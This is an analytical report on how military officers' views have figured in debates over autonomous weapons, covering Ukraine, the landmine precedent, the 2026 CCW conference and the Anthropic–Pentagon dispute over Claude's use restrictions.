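Ukrainian drone crews and their commanders know more than most retired generals about fighting with and against these weapons, but none of the surveys described here sampled them. Washington hears about their experience mostly from American officers and officials, who choose which lessons to pass on. Caine emphasized cheap precision weapons and said that in some places a new Russian recruit survives only 20 to 30 minutes at the front. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said the lesson from Ukraine was to adapt quickly, and that no single type of drone wins wars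 (reported by Vincent).

A respondent to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same war. This person pointed out that operators in Ukraine already use small piloted drones to hunt individual people ("human safari"), and argued that autonomy would make this much worse. The respondent wanted the United States to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

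Caine's main example from Ukraine may not involve an autonomous weapon. He described small piloted drones that use computer vision to keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts the link. If the pilot chose the target before losing contact, the Pentagon's definition would classify the drone as semi-autonomous. A ban that used this definition would not cover such drones unless their software could also pick a new target.

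The military value of full autonomy therefore depends partly on when jamming begins. In an invented example, an army launches 100 drones. Jamming cuts the link to 20 before their pilots find a target and to another 40 afterwards. Half of the drones that complete an attack hit something useful.

| Type of drone | Drones that complete an attack | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted all the way | 40 | 20 |
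| Pilot picks the target, software finishes the attack | 80 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 100 | 50 |

Software that finishes the attack doubles the number of hits, and full autonomy adds only ten more. If the enemy instead jams 60 drones before their pilots find a target and none afterwards, piloted drones and drones with that software both score 20 hits, while fully autonomous drones score 50. These figures also assume that the machine chooses targets as well as a pilot would. A campaign would learn more from asking Ukrainian crews which case is more common on their part of the front than from asking another general about autonomy.

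### Landmines and autonomous weapons compared

Campaigners often hope to repeat the success of the Ottawa treaty, which banned anti-personnel landmines. Autonomous weapons differ from landmines in military utility, mostly in ways that make them harder to ban.

| | Antipersonnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What they add | Delay infantry and protect anti-tank minefields from quick clearance | Strike despite jamming, need fewer operators and react faster than a crew |
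| What could replace them | Sensors, artillery, more troops and charges that a soldier sets off | Drones that finish an attack a person began, cable-guided drones and more pilots |
| Danger to their own side | Well documented in Korea and Vietnam | Plausible, with some warnings from automated air defence |
| Danger after the fighting | Years, unless the mines self-destruct | Mainly unexploded warheads |
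| Likely change in usefulness | Depends on the threat of invasion | Likely to grow as software improves |

The substitutes for autonomous weapons work but have limits. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, but the cable can snag or break and limits how far the drone can fly. More pilots would help only an army that can find and train them. Countries with small populations may see a shortage of pilots as the strongest reason for autonomy. The Australian forces have made a related argument. According to a planning document obtained by The Canberra Times, replacing a lost crew's experience can take years, while a new robot can receive the latest software as soon as it is built.

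The landmine campaign's best military argument was that mines endangered friendly troops, but campaigners have no comparable casualty records for autonomous weapons. A commander may also be able to recall a drone or switch it off, whereas a forgotten mine stays where it is. But a software error or a successful hack could affect every weapon of the same type at once, while a fault in a mine usually affects only that mine.

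Giving up autonomous weapons unilaterally also has different consequences from giving up mines. An army without mines can still clear or go around an enemy's minefield, but an army without autonomous weapons might face an opponent that needs fewer people and keeps attacking when its drones lose their signal. Many officers would therefore want strong evidence that rivals were complying, which is hard to get because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical.

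### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also creating a command that will have its own reasons to oppose limits. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command will be the military's twelfth combatant command. It will have some of the powers of a separate service, and each existing service will set up a component of it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

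Under an internal memo of November 30, the Pentagon was to instruct the services on career fields for robotics by December 4, confer with Congress about the Autonomous Warfare Command's powers by the end of that month, and send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, adds that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

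The new four-star commander's budget and staff will depend on unmanned weapons, and thousands of younger service members may build careers around them. Landmines never had a four-star advocate with such a stake in them. The generals who defended them in the 1990s were responsible for whole armies or for Korea, and mines were one tool among many. Advice from the serving military is therefore likely to become more favourable to unmanned weapons, and surveys from 2019 or 2023 may soon be out of date.

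The command could still accept some limits. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which can include remotely piloted drones, so a rule that a person must choose each target would restrict part of its arsenal without threatening its existence. The command will also produce officers who know how these weapons fail. Lee Butler became a valuable critic of nuclear weapons because he had commanded them, and a future critic of autonomous weapons may come from a similar post.

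### Which limits soldiers would accept

Requirements for accuracy and testing have the firmest support. The Australian trainees ranked accuracy and safety as the most important risks, Lushenko's officers trusted precise systems more, and Shanahan wants the government to be able to test AI independently. Even an officer who expects to use autonomous weapons has reason to want ones that work, but these requirements restrict a weapon only until it passes the tests.

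Human supervision of lethal force also has broad support in principle. Cooper says it is current practice, and Barrons said Britain would never give it up. Soldiers may disagree about specific rules, however. Requiring a person to select each target would rule out weapons that search an area for themselves, while requiring only that someone be able to switch the weapon off would allow many of them. The officers in Lushenko's study were relatively supportive of machine oversight on the battlefield, so a campaign should not assume that they would accept the stricter rule.

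Of the 111 practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 56 percent favoured banning lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Seventy percent would forbid AI from starting military action that could escalate a conflict between states, and almost all wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The respondents included retired generals or admirals, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, but also many civilian officials and academics, so the survey is better evidence of opinion among security professionals than among soldiers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, supported the survey.

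There is much less evidence of military support for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One anonymous respondent's appeal shows that the idea has a supporter in the security world, but not how many soldiers agree. The Australian trainees' priorities suggest how to argue for a ban. Between 83 and 89 percent thought it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to civilians, allies and their own forces, while fewer than 12 percent said the same about enemy combatants. Officers may therefore accept the argument that software cannot reliably tell a farmer from a fighter, but care less about sparing the fighter. The hardest objection to answer would come from Ukraine, where drones that attack individual soldiers are among the most useful weapons either side has.

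A ban on all autonomous weapons has the weakest military case. Soldiers who oppose "killer robots" in a poll may not be thinking of ships' automatic anti-missile guns, and a campaign that wanted their signatures would probably have to exempt those guns. Lushenko's results suggest that many officers would welcome rules based on international law, but he asked whether such rules increased their trust in a weapon, not whether they wanted a new treaty or would still want one if Russia and China refused to join.

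## Military voices in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons has relied far less on soldiers than the landmine campaign did. Its open letter for military personnel lists 53 endorsements, while scientists' appeals have drawn thousands of signatures. Most governments at the Geneva talks came to favour a binding instrument anyway, but they failed to secure negotiations on one in November 2026. The CCW decides by consensus, and the governments that refused include some of the strongest military powers.

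### The campaign's former officers

Campaigners were citing military opinion by January 2015, when Human Rights Watch (2015) addressed a gathering of AI researchers. It listed about two dozen Nobel Peace laureates and more than 70 faith leaders who supported a ban. For soldiers' views, it relied on the 2013 University of Massachusetts poll, which found strong opposition among people with military ties but had a small military sample.

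John MacBride's letter offered soldiers a way to speak for themselves. He served in the Canadian Army from 1969 to 2002 and then advised Canada's foreign ministry on disarmament until 2013, according to Just Security's *John MacBride*. In 2008 he was alternate head of the Canadian delegation at the Dublin talks that produced the treaty banning cluster munitions. He later consulted for Mines Action Canada, which helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons.

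Mines Action Canada published the letter as *The military personnel's call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, with translations into 14 languages, including Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Besides raising the moral objection and warning that enemies will acquire the weapons too, MacBride argues that machines are not accountable for their decisions and so "could and would attack with impunity". This is his answer to supporters who point out that machines do not get tired, angry or afraid. He also doubts that machines can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in wars against irregular forces. (The letter mistakenly says soldiers worry that machines "are capable" of doing this reliably.) He welcomes robots that find explosives or carry out search and rescue, and he exempts armed drones under human control from the ban.

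The letter says that no country has fielded fully autonomous weapons, but at the November 2026 conference Brazil's delegate said that such weapons were already in use. The letter also asks for a ban on any weapon that decides on its own to use force. Read literally, that ban would cover warships' automatic anti-missile guns.

The total of 53 endorsements does not show how senior the endorsers are. Even if all were senior, 53 is a small number for a letter open to serving and retired members of every armed force. MacBride retired two ranks below the lowest grade of general. His authority comes mostly from having negotiated a weapons treaty, and diplomats are more likely than the public to know what that involves.

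Lode Dewaegheneire, a former Belgian officer who advises Mines Action Canada, also came to the campaign from a national delegation. Stop Killer Robots presents a video of him as a former officer's perspective. Both men can tell a campaign how a defence ministry is likely to read a draft clause. But unlike Norman Schwarzkopf, who signed the 1996 landmine letter, neither has commanded a major force, so neither can contradict a chief of staff as a peer.

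The campaign also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when computers reported an incoming American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. His decision is a good example of a person correcting a machine, but one success does not show how often officers would do so, and Petrov was checking a warning rather than aiming a weapon.

Outreach to the military remains a minor part of campaigners' work. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a Harvard guide that draws on interviews with 14 campaigners, recommends alliances with groups that have helped before. It lists faith leaders, tech workers, youth and academics, "and even corporations, industry, and the military". The guide has advice on working with young people, businesses and other movements but none on recruiting veterans. It does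 suggest arguing that a ban protects a country's own soldiers by keeping a weapon out of enemies' hands, an argument veterans could make well.

### Why scientists became the main experts

The scientists' appeals were much larger. Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 warning of a "military AI arms race". Two years later 116 people wrote to the United Nations, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The signatories came from 26 countries, according to Common Dreams' *Demanding Ban on Killer Robots, Tech Experts Warn* (2017). Morris's *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (2017) notes that the letter was more cautious than the press release, which called for an international ban. The Future of Life Institute later organised a pledge, which was signed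 by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations.

| Appeal | Who supported it | Number | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | AI and robotics researchers | More than 3,000 | No military AI arms race |
| Letter to the UN, 2017 | Company founders, executives and researchers | 116 | Strict oversight; a ban, according to the press release |
| Future of Life Institute pledge | Organisations, academics, executives and politicians | Over 230 organisations and 3,000 individuals | Strong international norms, regulations and laws |
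| MacBride's letter | Serving and retired military personnel | 53 | A ban on development, deployment and use |

These totals are weak evidence of which profession is more opposed to the weapons, because serving personnel may fear for their careers if they sign, and nobody knows how many people in either profession saw the appeals. Stop Killer Robots does invite supporters to sign MacBride's letter, along with the researchers' letter and an interfaith statement.

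A better explanation is that scientists started the movement. Academics were warning about military robots in the early 2000s, and in 2009 some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Human Rights Watch took up the issue only in 2012 and 2013. The campaign against autonomous weapons therefore began with contacts in universities. The landmine campaign had wounded soldiers and contacts among generals from the beginning, because it had grown partly out of a veterans' foundation that fitted artificial legs.

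The early debate also suited scientists. Campaigners argued that software could not distinguish a civilian from a fighter, and a computer scientist can judge that better than an infantry officer. Few soldiers had fought with or against the weapons, so there was little combat experience to report. The company founders had the further advantage of arguing against their own financial interest, since they might have made money from military contracts.

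But scientists have no special knowledge of whether an army needs a weapon or whether rivals would obey a ban. Sir Richard Barrons, the retired British general, took advantage of this in 2017 when he answered the founders' letter by predicting that countries under pressure would ignore a ban. The founders' expertise in robotics gave them no way to refute a prediction about how states behave at war, which another general could have disputed with more authority.

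### Officers on the delegations

Officers also take part in the Geneva talks as members of national delegations. Belgium's delegation comes from its foreign and defence ministries, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a presentation by a Belgian foreign ministry official (Schelstraete, 2025). Delegations need people with operational experience because, as Schelstraete reports, governments have argued over whether a weapon may change its own objectives during a mission, how predictable it must be and whether it needs a switch to abort an attack.

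An abort switch, for example, works only if a signal can reach the weapon, and armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts that signal. An officer would see that a strict requirement for a working switch, though it sounds modest, could rule out the weapon in the conditions for which the army bought it. Depending on the government's instructions, the officer might then help close the loophole or argue for removing the requirement.

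Advice of this kind rarely appears in the public record. Schelstraete credits Belgium with adding the principle on human-machine interaction to the 11 guiding principles that the group of experts adopted in 2019, but he does not say whether a diplomat or an officer proposed it. Politicians partly shaped Belgium's wider position. In 2018 its parliament asked the government to work for a worldwide ban on killer robots and fully automated armed drones. Belgium chaired the group in 2021 and has co-sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the subject since 2023. A historian would need the defence ministry's advice from before and after the parliamentary vote to learn whether Belgian officers encouraged this policy or merely accepted it.

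Military arguments can also support the case against restrictions. Schelstraete quotes the American delegation as saying that "war is chaos and accidents, AI can help to reduce this". Veterans such as the former Ranger Ramos have described war in the same way, but the delegation uses that description to defend the technology. A campaign's former officers therefore have to argue with other people who know war and who may have more recent information.

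### The November 2026 conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, over 70 countries supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly had meanwhile voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to urge CCW members to finish their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the experts' final report for leaving out some of the progress they had made, but calls it enough to start from.

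The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 and ran through the night into Saturday, November 21. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Ireland and Belgium led the effort to secure a binding protocol. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

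The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia repeated that existing law is enough and objected to the procedure. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a binding agreement, according to the same account. China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or would consider one.

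Ukraine's position is surprising because few armies depend more on drones, but it makes sense if Ukraine expected a protocol to leave most of its weapons legal. The draft takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. A government could accept that without accepting the total ban in MacBride's letter. A campaign that wants officers to help with the present draft would do better to ask them about its terms.

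The conference agreed to a weaker mandate. The group of experts is to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expects the group to work out which weapons the law already allows states to forbid and which they should regulate.

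Switzerland called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign called it watered down. Switzerland has a point, since the previous mandate was only for "elements" of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. The conference also settled on a two-year timetable, though the United States had proposed five years. But any government that dislikes the text in 2028 can still block it, so the new mandate mainly improves the chance of a non-binding agreement.

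### Could more generals have changed the result?

Under a consensus rule, the chance that a restriction passes cannexceed the chance that its most reluctant opponent accepts it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States had a 10 percent chance of accepting a mandate to negotiate a treaty and Russia had a 2 percent chance, that they decided independently, and that every other state agreed. The chance of consensus would be 0.2 percent. If a letter from famous American generals raised the American chance to 50 percent, the chance of consensus would rise to 1 percent, and even certain American support would raise it only to 2 percent.

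The best argument that American generals could have mattered is that governments influence one another's decisions. If the United States had accepted a treaty, Russia would have had less support in blocking it and might have found that embarrassing. But diplomats already described Russia as isolated in its tactics during the conference, and it did not give way.

Russian officers would have had a more direct effect, and there is a precedent for recruiting them. Eighteen retired Russian generals and admirals signed the 1996 statement on nuclear weapons. But they signed in peacetime, when their government was already negotiating cuts with Washington. A Russian officer who called for limits on autonomous weapons in 2026 would be criticising weapons Russia is developing for the war in Ukraine.

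The growth in support for a treaty also suggests that campaigners did not need many soldiers to win over most governments. In early 2020 the campaign counted 30 CCW members that wanted a ban, and by November 2026 it counted 98 states that supported or would consider a binding instrument. The two figures measure different things, but the increase is large, and the campaign achieved it with a soldiers' letter that had 53 signatures. The governments it failed to win over include those with the most capable forces, where ministers are most likely to ask what the generals think. More military support would therefore have been most useful with those governments, but their serving chiefs could have argued against it.

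Retired officers may have had a better chance of influencing the details. American delegates were looking for a compromise, and a British or German general who publicly accepted a rule requiring human control could have made it easier for those governments to support stronger wording. Their support might have affected the mandate's language or timetable if Russia had been willing to accept the change.

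### What the landmine campaign's methods offer

In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign with earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They find that its work with governments, experts and other organisations resembles what succeeded before and seems to help here too. They think it was a mistake to copy the landmine campaign's message and to prepare to copy its move to another negotiating forum.

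The landmine campaign had a simple message, that mines maim civilians, and backed it with hospital records and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, and an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in software that the operator can switch on during a flight. Rosert and Sauer conclude that autonomy is hard to stigmatise as a kind of weapon because it is a function that many weapons can have. They also warn that better software could undermine the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

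They advise the campaign to argue instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and to ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control. Soldiers can help with both. MacBride's argument that killing requires the judgement and humanity of a person in uniform is close to the dignity argument, and it would still hold if the software improved. Serving commanders can also endorse a duty of human control more easily than a ban, because many say they already exercise such control. For the same reason, their endorsement might commit them to very little unless the treaty specifies what control requires.

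Blinding lasers are a closer precedent for work inside the CCW, since its members agreed to that ban by consensus. Instead of relying on public shaming, the Red Cross held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted its own policy against using the lasers and became a leading supporter of the protocol in 1995. It also secured the wording it wanted, which covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. So patient expert work can change a great power's position, especially when governments see little military need for the weapon. Few of the governments that resisted a treaty in 2026 see autonomous weapons that way.

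### A treaty outside the CCW

After the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged governments to "take the issue elsewhere". World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each gave up on the CCW after one failed attempt, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed for two review conferences over ten years; it has since stayed for a third.

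Governments could set up their own negotiations, as Canada did for landmines. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights in those talks, which could decide by a two-thirds majority and finished in 14 months. The General Assembly could also convene a conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and include countries that do not belong to the CCW. Their exclusion in November led the Egyptian delegation to shout at the chair. But the vote of 164 to 6 endorsed work inside the CCW, so it overstates support for a conference outside it. The Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025 but did not agree to a second round for 2026 after some states objected.

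Rosert and Sauer argued in 2020 against leaving the Geneva talks. They estimated that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones, and thought that the campaign lacked both enough states and a leading government such as Canada or Norway. It now has enough states, since 98 is about half the members of the United Nations. The seven countries that led the push in November could fill the leading role. Only 25 states had backed the declaration that preceded the cluster munition talks.

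Limited influence is still a weakness, because Britain, France, Germany and Japan were all reluctant in November. Rosert and Sauer proposed instead that the CCW decide by majority vote, which they say its founding convention permits. That would get a text adopted, but Russia and the United States could decline to join the resulting protocol, as they could with a separate treaty, and they might also stop attending the talks.

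A treaty without the major military powers could still affect them. The Ottawa treaty discouraged some non-members from using mines, partly because using them had become shameful. A similar stigma would be harder to create for autonomous weapons, because outsiders cannot tell whether a drone chose its own target. Members would also be giving up a weapon that a neighbour might keep. That risk can quickly come to seem too great, as it did for the five countries that recently left the Ottawa treaty.

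Retired officers would have more to do in this kind of process than they have had in Geneva. Each government would decide whether to sign, and no single refusal could stop the others. A respected general in Berlin or Tokyo could then bring one important country into the treaty, which is impossible in Geneva while Russia holds a veto. The Harvard guide already advises campaigners to work more in capitals and to support national groups, because officials trust people who understand their country's situation. NATO members, for example, would want to know whether their forces could keep fighting alongside American units that use autonomous weapons. A former commander of allied troops could answer that better than a computer scientist.

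## Retired officers in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Few generals supported the campaigners in Geneva, but eight retired generals and admirals sided with Anthropic within a week after the Pentagon cut off the company, which had restricted military use of its AI. They and the other former officials who supported Anthropic wrote mostly about the government's conduct, so the case is only an indirect test of military credibility on autonomous weapons.

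### The contract and the label

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said he based this judgment on his knowledge of how the company's models fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise in its own operations.

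On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The formal decision, dated March 3, relied on two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage. The Pentagon had never used the label against an American company.

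Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. If humans always make the final decision to shoot, as Admiral Cooper said days later, the restriction on autonomous warfare would have limited his forces little at the time. The Pentagon seemed to care more about who sets the limits, as General Shinseki reportedly did with landmines.

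### The letter to Congress

Thirty-five people wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees on March 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces their letter. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* put the military signatories first in its headline, but fewer than a quarter of the 35 were retired generals or admirals. The others included three former service secretaries (the civilians who head the Army, Navy and Air Force), a Harvard law professor and the president of a teachers' union.

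The eight officers had very different expertise. William Owens had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Vice Admiral Donald Arthur had been the Navy's surgeon general, and Rear Admiral Donald Guter its top lawyer. Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general, had run the National Security Agency when it monitored some Americans' communications without warrants after the attacks of September 2001. His support for a limit on domestic surveillance was therefore more clearly a statement against interest than anything the group wrote about weapons.

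Most of the letter was about the label. The signatories wrote that Congress had created it to keep out foreign adversaries, and that using it to punish an American company would scare other technology firms away from government work and weaken the United States in its AI race with other countries. They also thought that coercing a company this way raised serious First Amendment concerns.

They also defended limits on autonomous weapons directly, calling Anthropic's two principles "not fringe positions" and writing that a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons was consistent with the laws of war. They asked Congress to set the limits in law, because a contract dispute was the wrong place to settle them.

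The signatories overstated their case when they said that the Pentagon's published policies "echo the sentiment" of these principles, because the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons. The letter's principle was also narrower than it looks, since it covered only weapons that choose and attack targets "without human oversight". A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is autonomous under the directive but might be acceptable under the letter.

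The signatories argued that limits were lawful and widely supported. They could have made this argument without military expertise. Unlike the officers who wrote about landmines in 1996, they did not claim that American forces could manage without the weapons in question, and they wrote that they recognised "the critical importance of giving our warfighters every advantage".

### The officers' brief

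The following week, 22 former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief in the federal court in San Francisco where Anthropic was suing the government. Newsday reported that they included Hayden and Thad Allen, a retired admiral who had led the Coast Guard.

*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the main arguments of the retired officers' brief. The group wrote that a military "grounded in the rule of law" grows weaker when the government acts without a legal basis. It accused civilian leaders of misusing national security powers as "retribution" against a company that had displeased them. It also argued that the label would damage the military's partnerships with technology companies, which would make it harder to equip troops with the best technology. According to Newsday, the group added that sudden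 uncertainty about software already embedded in many military systems could disrupt planning and endanger troops during operations.

A reader could accept all of these arguments and still want the Pentagon to have autonomous weapons. The last one depends on Claude being useful to troops. Retired commanders are well placed to judge what happens when a force suddenly loses a tool it relies on. The group was therefore using real military expertise, but to support keeping an AI system in service.

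Others told the same court that autonomous weapons should have limits. As in Geneva, the technical arguments for restraint came mostly from people who build AI. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Microsoft said that American AI should not start a war without human control, and a group of Catholic ethicists supported Anthropic's position on both surveillance and weapons.

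The officers had good reason to concentrate on the law, because a judge could decide whether Hegseth had exceeded his powers but not whether autonomous weapons were a good idea. The narrower argument was also easier to sign, since even an officer who favoured such weapons could object to the label. The 22 signatures are therefore weak evidence of what retired officers think of autonomous weapons.

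In May, a group using the same description, "Former Service Secretaries and Retired Senior Military Officers", joined the Vet Voice Foundation (2026) on a brief in an unrelated case, the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Trump. If many of the same people signed both briefs, a senator might reasonably see the Anthropic brief as part of a wider legal opposition to the administration. The Anthropic brief would then be weaker evidence about AI, though this would not weaken its legal arguments.

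Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Pentagon AI projects, has made a military argument closer to Amodei's. He and Philip Reiner, who signed the letter to Congress, warned that algorithms fail where data is worst and testing falls short. Their warning supports Amodei's view that a model can be useful for analysis and still be unfit to choose targets, although they were writing about military AI in general.

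### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth, a former Army National Guard officer, framed the dispute as a matter of soldiers' lives. He wrote that a company's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". The detailed argument came from a civilian, Emil Michael. He was the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, and he then wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the label. Another civilian, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, defended the label after the government lost in San Francisco. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

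Many officers would probably share that worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to call a supplier during an attack. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

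Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court in Washington on April 22, lists the outside groups that had taken part in the case there. Dozens had supported the company, including the retired officers, and none had supported the Pentagon. This imbalance is only weak evidence of what military figures thought, because the Pentagon had not yet filed its main brief and outside supporters usually wait for it. Officers who agreed with Hegseth also had less need to go to court, since he was already making their case.

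### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks one label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the other label |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most claims |
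| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other label, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the publicly disputed question of who should decide what military AI may safely do was "not for this Court to answer". She considered only whether the government had broken the law by doing more than switching suppliers.

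In August Lin ruled against the government, finding that it had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law Hegseth had used was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover open disagreement over a contract. The day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

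In deciding Anthropic's claims, Lin cited briefs in which trade associations and AI employees described how the government's actions were frightening contractors and discouraging debate, but she did not cite the retired officers. Sworn statements from Anthropic's staff mattered much more. The staff explained that the company cannot see, change or shut down Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not dispute this. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, and the district court could reject this main fear of his using technical evidence that retired generals were unlikely to have.

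The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 lists the officers' brief among the papers the judges considered when they first took up the case and refused to suspend the label. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The officers had argued that the label itself could harm the forces, but the judges counted military need only in the government's favor.

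Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

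Hegseth and the retired officers had made opposite predictions about readiness, and the majority gave weight to Hegseth's because he was responsible for the decision. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Krumins and Ligon (2026) summarise the majority as holding that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. General Luck had dismissed a retired officer's advice about mines in Korea on similar grounds. Retired officers are therefore at a disadvantage in any court that defers to the defence secretary on national security, however well they know the subject.

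A warning about AI can also help the other side in court. Anthropic had refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare partly because Claude can behave in ways its makers did not intend. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. A retired officer who testifies that AI is too unpredictable to choose targets should expect a government lawyer to use that testimony in the same way.

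On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

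### Congress

The letter's signatories had asked Congress to limit autonomous weapons by law, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee moved towards this by adding its rules on human supervision to the draft defence bill. The rules drew on bills from Jack Reed and Mark Kelly, both veterans. Reed was also one of the letter's four addressees.

The committee's rule resembles the letter's call for human oversight, but it is looser than Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare because it would allow a weapon to choose its own targets as long as an operator could step in.

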